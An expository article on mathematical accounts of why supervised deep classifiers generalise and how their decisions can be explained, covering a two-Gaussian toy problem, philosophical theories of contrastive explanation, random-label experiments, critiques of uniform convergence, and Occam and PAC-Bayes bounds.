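# Mathematical accounts of how supervised deep networks generalise and reach their decisions

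## Deep classifiers and the questions asked about them

A supervised deep network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples labelled with the right answer. Many such networks are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input may be an image, a sound or a piece of text, and the classes may be things such as "car" and "bicycle".

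Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a single artificial neuron, in 1958. Mathematical interest in deep networks, which connect many layers of similar neurons, revived after 2012, when a network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, recall that mathematicians at first concluded that nobody understood why the technology worked so well, and that there were good reasons to think it should not. They judge that the field has since matured but that many questions remain open. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, count among the central open questions when and why networks with more adjustable parameters than training examples do well on new data.

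### From input to label

Deep networks are built from neurons. A neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function, to the total. Its output is σ(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights. The most popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Another common choice, tanh, maps every number into the range from −1 to 1.

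A layer is a group of neurons that share the same input. With the weights of a layer in a matrix W and its biases in a vector b, a network with two hidden layers computes

h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂), z = W₃h₂ + b₃.

The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the list of numbers that a hidden layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Nonlinear activation functions make depth useful, because a chain of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

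The numbers in z are the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The softmax probabilities are positive and sum to one, and the classifier picks the class with the largest probability. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. A two-class network therefore needs only one output, the score of class 1 minus the score of class 0. This difference is also called a logit, and softmax then reduces to the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

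The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the preferred class changes. With two classes, it lies where the logit is zero, so each class has probability one half. With more classes, it lies where two of them tie for the highest score.

The Jacobian, J, also recurs throughout the mathematics. It is the matrix of derivatives of a later layer or the output with respect to the input, so if the input changes by a small step δ, that layer or output changes by roughly Jδ. A nonlinear network generally has a different Jacobian at every input.

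### How training sets the weights

Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For classification, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The average loss over the training set is called the empirical risk.

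Gradient descent lowers this average step by step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule in one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)).

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size, or learning rate. The weights start at random values. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule layer by layer, and practitioners usually estimate it from a small random batch of examples at each step. As Petersen and Zech point out, the loss of a deep network is typically not a convex function of its weights, so in general nothing guarantees that the procedure finds the lowest point, though in practice it often finds useful weights.

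The goal of training is generalisation, which means performing well on inputs that training did not use, rather than low loss on the training set. Researchers hold back a separate test set to measure this. As *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes it, they accept the network if it does well on the test set, and otherwise change the settings and train again. The formal version assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. The risk is the expected loss on a new example from that distribution, and a network overfits if its risk is much larger than its empirical risk.

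Classical statistics bounds the gap between a classifier's error on its training data and its error on new data by a measure of how complex the available functions are, divided by the number of training examples. For a network, that complexity grows roughly with the number of parameters. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes networks with many billions of parameters as common, and where parameters outnumber examples these bounds are too loose to be informative. Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, yet they usually generalise when trained on real ones.

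### Two Gaussian clouds

The distribution of real images has no known formula, so it is hard to say what a perfect classifier would do. A toy problem with known distributions avoids this difficulty. It has two equally likely classes in the plane, both Gaussian with variance one in every direction. Class 0 has mean (−1, 0) and class 1 has mean (1, 0), so the midline between the means is the vertical axis. The signed distance from this midline, positive on the side of class 1, is r = x₁.

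What is the probability that a point at x belongs to class 1? The density of a cloud at x is proportional to exp(−d²/2), with d the distance from x to its mean. Since the classes are equally likely, the logarithm of the odds is half the difference of the squared distances:

½[(x₁ + 1)² − (x₁ − 1)²] = 2x₁ = 2r.

The vertical coordinate cancels, and converting the log-odds to a probability gives sigmoid(2r). This is a special case of a theorem in *Dynamics to decision* by Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026). They prove that for two round Gaussian classes with equal variance, the probability is sigmoid(αr), where α is the distance between the means divided by the variance.

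| Signed distance r | Ideal logit 2r | Ideal probability of class 1 | Chance that the ideal label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (mean of class 0) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 (midline) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 (mean of class 1) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The best rule is to answer "class 1" to the right of the midline and "class 0" to the left. It still makes mistakes because the clouds overlap. The horizontal coordinate of a class 0 point has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so the point falls on the wrong side when it lies more than one standard deviation to the right of the mean. This happens with probability 1 − Φ(1), about 15.9 per cent, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Class 1 has the same error rate by symmetry. Statisticians call the ideal rule the Bayes classifier and its error rate the Bayes error.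 No amount of data or computing power can reduce the error below this rate, because both classes produce points at the same places and a point's position is the only information available to the classifier. If the clouds were twice as wide around the same means, the Bayes error would rise to 31 per cent.

Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) show in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* that an invertible transformation of the input does not change the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve. A layer can therefore rearrange the data so that a simple final step separates the classes, but it cannot lower the Bayes error, and it may raise it if it discards information. The Bayes error of real data generally cannot be calculated, because that would require knowing the full distribution. So Theisen and colleagues built synthetic versions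 of standard image sets with a known Bayes error, and found that leading networks came very near the optimum on some of them but not on others.

On the toy problem, a trained network comes very close to the ideal rule. Panahi and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, four tanh neurons and one output, 17 adjustable numbers in all, on 20,000 points from two Gaussian classes with α = 2. It labelled 83.67 per cent of 30,000 new points correctly, against 83.69 per cent for the ideal rule on the same points, and its decision boundary lay on average 0.02 units from the true midline. Its probabilities were also accurate, which the choice of loss explains. If 73 per cent of the points at some location belong to class 1, the expected cross-entropy there, −0.73 log p − 0.27 log(1 − p), has its only minimum at p = 0.73. Training therefore pushes the output towards the true probability, provided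 the network is flexible enough and has enough data.

A network with two hidden ReLU neurons is small enough to follow by hand on this problem. One neuron computes max(0, x₁), the other computes max(0, −x₁), and the output is twice the first minus twice the second. This equals 2x₁, the ideal logit. For the input (0.5, 3), the representation is (0.5, 0), the logit is 1 and the probability of class 1 is 0.73. The Jacobian of the logit is (2, 0) everywhere, so a step of 0.01 to the right raises the logit by 0.02 and a step upwards leaves it unchanged. The Jacobian of the probability varies with x₁. Its horizontal entry is 0.5 on the midline, 0.39 at x₁ = 0.5 and only 0.04 at x₁ = 2, where the probability is already close to 1.

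### Three different questions

People who ask why deep networks work may mean different things. Kutyniok's conference talk *The Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2020) sorted the open problems into expressivity, learning, generalisation and interpretability. Expressivity, the question of which functions a network can represent, is the best understood of these. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer of enough sigmoid-like neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes. But the theorem does not give the weights or the number of neurons needed, and Bandeira and colleagues stress that it explains little about why deep learning succeeds.

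Three other questions are harder, and discussions often run them together.

One question is why the network has a low expected error, a single number that measures its average error on new data. The answer has to involve the data distribution and the training procedure as well as the trained network. For the 17-parameter network above, the low error is fairly easy to explain, since 20,000 examples are ample to determine so few parameters. It is harder to explain when a network has far more parameters than training examples.

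A network's accuracy does not determine how its layers transform their inputs. If we give the hand-built network a third hidden neuron that computes max(0, x₂) and has an output weight of zero, every probability stays the same, and so do the boundary and the error rate. But the hidden representation now carries information about height that it did not carry before. Panahi and colleagues start from the more general observation that two classifiers can share a decision boundary even though their layers stretch the space around the inputs very differently.

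One question is why a network gave a particular label to a particular input. The hand-built network labels the point (0.5, 3) as it does because the horizontal coordinate is positive, and the height plays no part. Suppose the point came from class 0, as 27 per cent of the points at that distance do. The label is then wrong, but the explanation is unchanged. Explaining a decision therefore does not show that the decision is correct or that the rule will hold up elsewhere. Similarly, anyone can fully explain each answer from a lookup table of the training examples, but the table has no answer for a new input.

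A network can have excellent test accuracy and still misclassify inputs that are very close to ordinary images. Petersen and Zech describe these inputs, called adversarial examples, which differ from a correctly classified image too slightly for the eye to notice. A theorem about expected error is therefore of limited use to a patient who wants to know why a network flagged one particular scan, and there is disagreement about what would count as a satisfactory answer for that patient.

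Philosophers of science divide opacity in somewhat different ways. Stein and Raidl separate prediction opacity, which is ignorance of which real-world patterns the trained function encodes, from learning opacity, which is ignorance of how the weights evolve during training. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists several related but non-equivalent pairs of terms. One pair, from Anders Søgaard, is inference-opacity, which concerns why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opacity, which concerns why the training data led to the network's parameter values.

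### Complexity rather than secrecy

Anyone who has a deep network's files can inspect it. Simon and colleagues note that an experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, and that few fast-moving sciences have such open access to the equations that govern their subject. In their view, networks are still hard to understand because the dynamics of learning are nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional, and the data is hard to describe simply. The training method is also well known. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) remarks that students in a first course often write their own backpropagation, and locates the opacity in the trained network.

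Jenna Burrell's 2016 list of the sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* also reports, includes corporate and state secrecy, technical illiteracy, scale and complexity. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can't study them. Publishing the weights would solve that problem but not the opacity due to scale and complexity, which the company's own engineers face even though they can see every weight.

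The toy networks illustrate the difference. Anyone can read the rule off the hand-built one. The trained network has only 17 numbers but is already harder to read, because its four tanh curves overlap and partly cancel, and no single weight contains the simple rule "look at the horizontal coordinate". With billions of weights, the formula is still exact but too large for anyone to grasp. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that a network is fully transparent as mathematics, but that its expression generally can't be interpreted in terms of the things the data describes.

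Researchers disagree about whether more work will remove this obstacle. Stein and Raidl argue that some of it may be irreducible, at least for the learning process, because small differences in the starting weights or training data can grow into large ones, and removing that sensitivity would change how networks learn. Simon and colleagues expect to find regularities beneath the complexity, as physicists did in gases, where a few aggregate quantities obey simple laws although nobody tracks the individual molecules. Both could be right, since a law for aggregates can hold even if the path of each weight is unpredictable. But such a law would mainly describe average performance, and would not answer the patient's question about a particular scan.

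## What would count as explaining a decision

Whether an account of a classifier explains anything depends on what the questioner wants to know. The philosopher van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that context determines which question the words express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes how other philosophers have treated explanation as deducing from laws, tracing a causal mechanism or unifying many facts.

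Researchers and philosophers repeatedly raise six requirements for a rigorous account. The table lists each one with a result that would show it is not met.

| Requirement | Result that would show it unmet |
|---|---|
| 1. Predict performance on new data | The measured error on new inputs falls outside the predicted range |
| 2. Say why this class and not another, and what change would flip the answer | Someone makes the named change and the label stays the same, or the stated reason applies equally to the rival class |
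| 3. Describe how the layers produce the answer | Someone alters the named hidden quantity and the output does not change as described |
| 4. Say why training led there | Retraining without the supposed cause gives the same behaviour |
| 5. State its conditions and its error | The conditions hold, but the error exceeds the stated limit |
| 6. Be short enough for a person to check | A competent reader cannot use it to work out the network's answer in a reasonable time |

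### Who asks for what

Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts predictability, reproducibility and explainability among the criteria for scientific knowledge of AI. Scaling laws, which are empirical formulas for how the loss falls as networks and datasets grow, partly meet the demand for predictability. But Nguyen complains that existing theory often fails to state in advance the conditions under which a network will generalise or remain reliable.

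Researchers who try to reverse-engineer trained networks want explanations to describe a mechanism. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as valid only if it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a step-by-step causal chain and yields testable predictions. A description of input-output behaviour alone does not meet these criteria, since two networks can share a decision boundary and differ internally.

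Simon and colleagues want the account to include the training process as well. They compare training to evolution, without which the parts of an organism make little sense. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier that treated snow as the sign of a wolf because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Retraining it on wolves photographed on grass would test that explanation.

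Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, treat brevity as necessary for interpretability because people can read and remember only so much, but not as sufficient. By contrast, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, count the Linux operating system's source code as interpretable even though it might overwhelm a developer.

### Why this and not that

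The demand for a contrast has the longest philosophical history. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton starts from the observation that the same cause can explain an event to one person but not to another. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had a famine when other drought-stricken countries had none. The explanation for that difference may be that the government failed to store food. Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

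David Lewis proposed that a good answer cites a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. His example was his own decision to visit Monash University rather than Oxford. Lipton objects that if both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would pass this test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would not explain the choice. Lipton's own "difference model" requires a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Under this model, the Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford did not send one.

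*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) applies the idea to an imaginary classifier of arthropods. The animal's six legs are enough to explain why the classifier labelled an image "beetle" rather than "spider". Flies also have six legs, so if the foil is "fly", the explanation must mention another feature, such as the number of eyes. Likewise, an explanation of a real classifier's choice between two labels can leave out anything that raises both logits equally, because only the difference between them matters. A contrast therefore helps keep an explanation short. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a job applicant. Both hired and rejected candidates applied, so an explanation of why someone was hired rather than rejected can leave out the application.

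*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "why P rather than Q?" from "why P here but Q there?". A patient may ask why the network flagged this scan rather than clearing it, or why it flagged this year's scan but cleared last year's. Lipton's model applies directly to the second question, which compares two real scans, but less easily to the first, because nobody can observe the same case turning out differently. Networks are unusual in that an experimenter can change the input and run the network again.

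Lipton notes that it is vague to ask what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different, and many changes to an image could flip its label. A common remedy is to ask for the smallest change. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes this exact for classifiers by collecting all the inputs that change the label and are at the minimum distance from the original.

Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* also discusses Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that a plain question of fact, typically asked out of curiosity, should be answered with an uninterrupted causal chain. Such a question is closer to a request for the mechanism.

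### Two clouds, then cats and dogs

The hand-built network for the two Gaussian clouds, whose logit is 2x₁, comes close to meeting all six requirements. Its error rate is 1 − Φ(1), or 15.9 per cent, so it should make about 1,587 mistakes on 10,000 new points, with a standard deviation of 37. A count of 1,800 would refute the account. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, so moving the point (0.5, 3) left by more than 0.5 flips its label, while moving it vertically has no effect. A reader can follow the two hidden neurons by hand, and the decision rule fits in a sentence.

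Even in this example, the best boundary depends on the class proportions. If nine in ten points came from class 0, the log-odds would become 2x₁ − log 9, and the best boundary would move to x₁ = 1.10. The network would still misclassify 15.9 per cent of points, but the best boundary would misclassify only 7 per cent.

The example is weakest at explaining training, because nobody trained the hand-built network. For the trained network with four tanh neurons, the loss function explains why the output approaches the true probability, but not why the 17 parameters took their particular values. Reordering the neurons, or reversing the sign of every parameter attached to one of them, leaves the function unchanged. At least 4! × 2⁴ = 384 settings therefore compute the same function, and which one training reaches depends largely on the random starting weights.

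Nobody can write down the function that a network should compute for photographs of cats and dogs. Simon and colleagues invite readers to try it from pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because of this difficulty. Researchers have no formula for the distribution of photographs, so they cannot derive an error like 1 − Φ(1) and have to measure it instead. They also cannot state the conditions precisely because, as Nguyen notes, there is no robust general criterion for when an input is too unlike the training data.

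A contrastive question, such as why a network answered "cat" rather than "dog", has an exact answer in terms of pixels. That answer may be useless, though, because a change too small to see can turn "cat" into "dog". The person asking wants an explanation in terms of features such as ears or muzzles. Zhang and colleagues' definition of interpretability requires this kind of explanation, in terms drawn from knowledge of the task.

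Without the target function, nobody can prove that the network identifies cats correctly. But experimenters can still check an account of how the network reaches its answers, because the account has to match the network rather than the truth about cats, and they can run the network as often as they like.

### Exactness against brevity

Some of the requirements conflict. For example, each condition added to an account makes it longer. The sharpest conflict is between exactness and brevity. Demichelis recalls Borges's story of an empire whose cartographers drew a map as large as the territory, which later generations found useless. A full copy of the weights is like that map, exact but too long to be useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that without a demand for simplicity, a network could serve as its own explanation.

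*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) states the conflict as a theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation's complexity is lower than the network's by more than a fixed constant, the two must disagree on at least one input. This is because an explanation that agreed on every input would itself be a program for the network's function, so that function could not need a longer one. The theorem still leaves room for simple explanations, since the disagreement might concern one odd image in trillions, and a network with a huge file of weights may still compute a function with a short program.

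Suzuki and Wang prove a related inequality for systems that may give random outputs. Up to terms of logarithmic size,

expected log-perplexity + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ expected complexity of the correct output given the input.

Perplexity measures how badly the system predicts the correct outputs. An explanation is completely faithful if someone can compute the system's output probabilities from it to any precision. In a complex environment, a system that performs well cannot have a short explanation that is also completely faithful, so Suzuki and Wang advise explaining only the parts that matter for the application. This is a serious limit for systems that write essays or draw pictures, because their outputs can take many bits to specify. A network that labels one image at a time as "cat" or "dog" outputs only one bit, so the right-hand side of the inequality is tiny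 and the inequality rules out almost nothing.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the trade-off on classifiers small enough to check completely. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and wrote computer-assisted proofs that their accuracy is at least a certain value.

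| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every possible input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Rely on a fuller account of the algorithm | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The networks' actual accuracy averaged 99.92 per cent, but the accuracy that could be guaranteed depended on the proof. Splitting the networks into paths cuts the work of the proof about four-million-fold and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. A further 16-fold cut lowers it by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues had found that the networks attend most to the largest number and copy it, but this description leaves small, irregular parts of the weights unexplained, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. "Largest" is well defined, so the loss does not come from a vague target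 function. The size of the loss may not be fixed either, because Gross and colleagues also found evidence that more faithful descriptions gave tighter guarantees.

### Seven aims for a theory

Simon and colleagues list seven desiderata for the theory they hope for, which they call learning mechanics:

- **Fundamental:** it starts from a first-principles description of training.
- **Mathematical:** it makes unambiguous quantitative statements.
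- **Predictive:** simple, repeatable measurements support its claims.
- **Comprehensive:** it covers training, hidden representations and final weights in a single picture, without trying to describe every detail.
- **Intuitive:** it offers simple insight rather than technical complexity.
- **Useful:** it reduces trial and error in choosing training settings, guides the design of datasets and supports work on AI safety.
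- **Humble:** it is explicit about where it breaks down.

Five of the six requirements closely resemble items on this list. The contrastive requirement has no close match because the theory is mainly about aggregate quantities and average cases.

Simon and colleagues assign different questions to three levels of study. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning. Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the algorithms inside trained networks, would be its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals would be its psychology. They expect all three to be necessary, with mechanistic interpretability connecting the other two. Under this division, the patient's question belongs mostly to mechanistic interpretability. Nguyen is less confident that the levels can be separated, because it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons,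 interactions between layers, the training procedure, the data or a mixture of these.

### The case against asking

Zhang and colleagues say that explanations should ideally be logical if-then rules, or something that people can turn into such rules. Demichelis thinks this is the wrong thing to ask for, drawing on Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word lies in its use. People learn "cat" by being shown cats, and any rule they wrote down would need a further rule for applying it, and so on without end. Supervised training also works by showing examples. Engineers turned to it because they could not list the rules, so Demichelis finds it "nonsensical" to look for the rules afterwards. On this view, the network calls one animal a cat and another a dog because people showed it examples and asked for the most statistically efficient way of matching them. Demichelis still sees a moral duty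 to attempt partial interpretations, since these systems can discriminate against people.

Demichelis gives good reason to doubt that a network's decisions can be stated as a short, exact rule in words that people already use, such as a tidy definition of "cat". The argument is weaker against the other requirements. A trained classifier is a fixed function, and a computer can apply it without interpreting any rule, so the regress stops there. Anyone with the network can also find out whether it would still answer "wolf" with the snow removed.

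Nguyen raises the same doubt, asking whether explanation can remain a central requirement of scientific rigour if networks carry out computations that have no succinct description, or whether the field needs standards that relax the demand for interpretability. Nguyen observes that practitioners already rely on testing and monitoring instead of understanding. But testing would not have exposed the classifier that used snow to identify wolves if the wolves in the test set also appeared in snow, as they did in the training set.

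Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, argues against giving up on understanding, because nobody can govern a system that nobody understands. Park wants AI systems that do consequential reasoning to put their decisive claims in a form that software can check. This would ease the conflict with brevity, because software can check proofs that are far too long for a person to check. Park concedes that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. In the cat-and-dog problem, the question is hard to specify because a proof that the network recognises cats would need a formal definition of a cat.

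## The view that networks generalise because they find simple solutions

A simple rule that fits many examples is unlikely to fit them all by luck, so it will probably do well on new examples too. Much of the mathematical work on why networks have a low expected error tries to make this idea precise, but "simple" is hard to define. For decades statisticians measured the flexibility of the whole set of functions a method could choose from, but that measure does not explain why deep networks generalise.

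### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the networks again with the same settings. The table gives results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (adding slightly altered copies of the images). With the true labels, all three networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy.

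| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

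An upper bound on the error on new images that depends only on the functions a network can represent, the number of training examples and the training error must be the same for both Inception runs, because all three are identical. With random labels, the error on new images was about 90 per cent, so a correct bound must be at least that high for the true labels too, although the actual error there was 14 per cent. Bounds based on two standard measures, the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, are of this kind because neither measure takes the true labels into account. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a set of functions can label in every possible way, and Rademacher complexity measures how well the set can fit coin-flip labels.

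In the experiment, ordinary training reached functions that fit pure noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why this counts against the idea that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the huge set of functions a network can represent. Explicit penalties are not the main reason for good generalisation either. Adding both weight decay and data augmentation raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent.

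### The case against uniform convergence

The classical guarantees rest on uniform convergence, which means that, for most training sets, every function in a class has a training error close to its error on new data. After the random-label experiment, theorists tried to narrow the class to the functions that training favours on real data, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values.

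In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that bounds of this kind can get worse as data is added. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. Ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of nearly five. The problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch.

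They also proved that in some cases no choice of class can help. Their simplest example is a linear classifier trained on n examples with labels y = 1 or y = −1. Each input consists of a signal, 2yu, which carries the label, and Gaussian noise in D dimensions with a squared length of about 32. Here u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. Starting from zero, a single pass of gradient descent sets the signal weights to 2nu and the noise weights to the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

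On any input, the signal part adds 4 to the score in favour of the correct label. On a training example, the noise part adds about 32, because the weights contain that example's noise. On a new example, the noise part adds a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, this is about 1, so the signal nearly always outweighs the noise and the classifier generalises well. But if someone reverses the sign of the noise in every training example, the score for each becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier mislabels them all.

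The reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform guarantee has to cover most data sets, and the small collection it can exclude must be the same for every function. The data sets it covers therefore always include the reversed data set of some good classifier. That classifier has an error near 0 on new data but an error of 1 on the reversed data set. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the guarantee is then nearly useless, even if the class contains only functions that training would return, all with tiny test error.

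They observed the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden ReLU neurons, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They conjecture that trained networks are simple on a large scale but have many microscopic irregularities, which depend on the training set and seldom affect new inputs.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replies that the bound need not apply to the trained classifier directly. The paper bounds that classifier's error through a surrogate, a related classifier that fits the training data less well but belongs to a class where uniform convergence works. In the linear example, an obvious surrogate sets all the noise weights to zero. The trained classifier's error on new data is then at most the surrogate's error plus the share of new inputs on which the two disagree. This makes uniform convergence usable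 where the noise and the signal are known in advance. For a real network, the approach requires finding a good surrogate and showing that it agrees with the network on new data.

### Counting bits instead of functions

Another approach asks how simple the chosen function is, whatever else the network could have represented. Before seeing the data, assign each possible function h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every function satisfies

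error on new data ≤ training error + √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / (2n)).

This is often called the Occam bound. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a short proof. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, which implies that for one function fixed in advance, the error on new data exceeds the training error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to P(h)δ for each function h and solving for t gives the square root above. The probability that at least one function breaks its own limit is at most the sum of all the P(h)δ, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, all the limits hold together, including the one for whichever function training picks.

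A prior P amounts to a code that describes each function h in log₂ 1/P(h) bits, so a function with a short description gets a small penalty. The penalties for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 are as follows.

| Description of the trained classifier | Length in bits | Added to the training error |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Short | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| Long | 100,000 | 0.83 |
| Reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes | about 166,000 | 1.07 |
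| Small Inception network, 32 bits per weight | about 53 million | 19 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the last two guarantees are useless, or "vacuous" in the field's terminology. A vacuous guarantee is the right result for the network trained on random labels. Each random label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to specify, so in any code fixed in advance, a function that fits them all almost certainly needs a description of nearly 3.3 bits per label or more. A function that fits the true labels may have a much shorter description, so the Occam bound can distinguish the two Inception runs, which the VC dimension cannot. Getting a useful guarantee from the Occam bound requires compressing the network to less than about 18 kilobytes without losing much accuracy.

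### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds save further bits by allowing for imprecision. If any value in a tenth of a weight's plausible range works equally well, specifying that weight takes only 3.3 bits instead of 32. These bounds replace the single function h with a probability distribution Q over good solutions, and log 1/P(h) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q departs from the prior P. One version is

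average error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)).

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first non-vacuous guarantees for networks of practical size, but called them far from tight. It estimated that the guarantee would become tight if a network with 90 per cent training accuracy and 70 per cent test accuracy could be compressed to 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size then achieved. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the Occam bound would then limit the error to about 36 per cent, compared with an actual test error of 30 per cent.

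Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, built compression into training. They wrote the weights as θ = θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is here a fixed random matrix and w is a list of far fewer numbers than the network has weights. Since θ₀ and P do not depend on the data, only w has to be described. They trained w, rounded its entries to a few learned values and gave the common values shorter codes. A longer w fits the data better but takes more bits to describe, so they searched for the length that best balanced the two.

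| Data set | Error guarantee, prior fixed before seeing data | Error guarantee, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The guarantees in the last column are much tighter but explain much less, because they start from a network already trained on part of the data and use the rest mostly as a test set. Lotfi and colleagues found that testing that first network on the remaining data gives guarantees at least as good as earlier ones of this type, so they consider the fixed-prior column more informative. For CIFAR-10, that column shows that the network does much better than guessing, which would be wrong 90 per cent of the time, but it leaves most of the network's accuracy unexplained.

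*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) derives tighter formulas for the guarantee and a way to minimise the guarantee itself during training. The paper describes its CIFAR-10 guarantees as the first that are not vacuous, although Lotfi and colleagues had published non-vacuous guarantees for CIFAR-10 three years earlier.

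*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports an upper bound of 8.78 per cent on the error of an image classifier with 4.2 million parameters and a test error of 0.82 per cent. A classical PAC-Bayes bound on the same network's weights gives 946.8 per cent. The new method uses distributions over data instead of weights, so its bound does not depend on the size of the network. For this network and two smaller ones, with about 102,000 and 601,000 parameters, the bound equals the training error plus 8.70 percentage points. Because the added term is the same for all three, it cannot explain why one generalises better than another. The term would also have to be about ten times as large for the bound to hold for a network that had memorised random labels.

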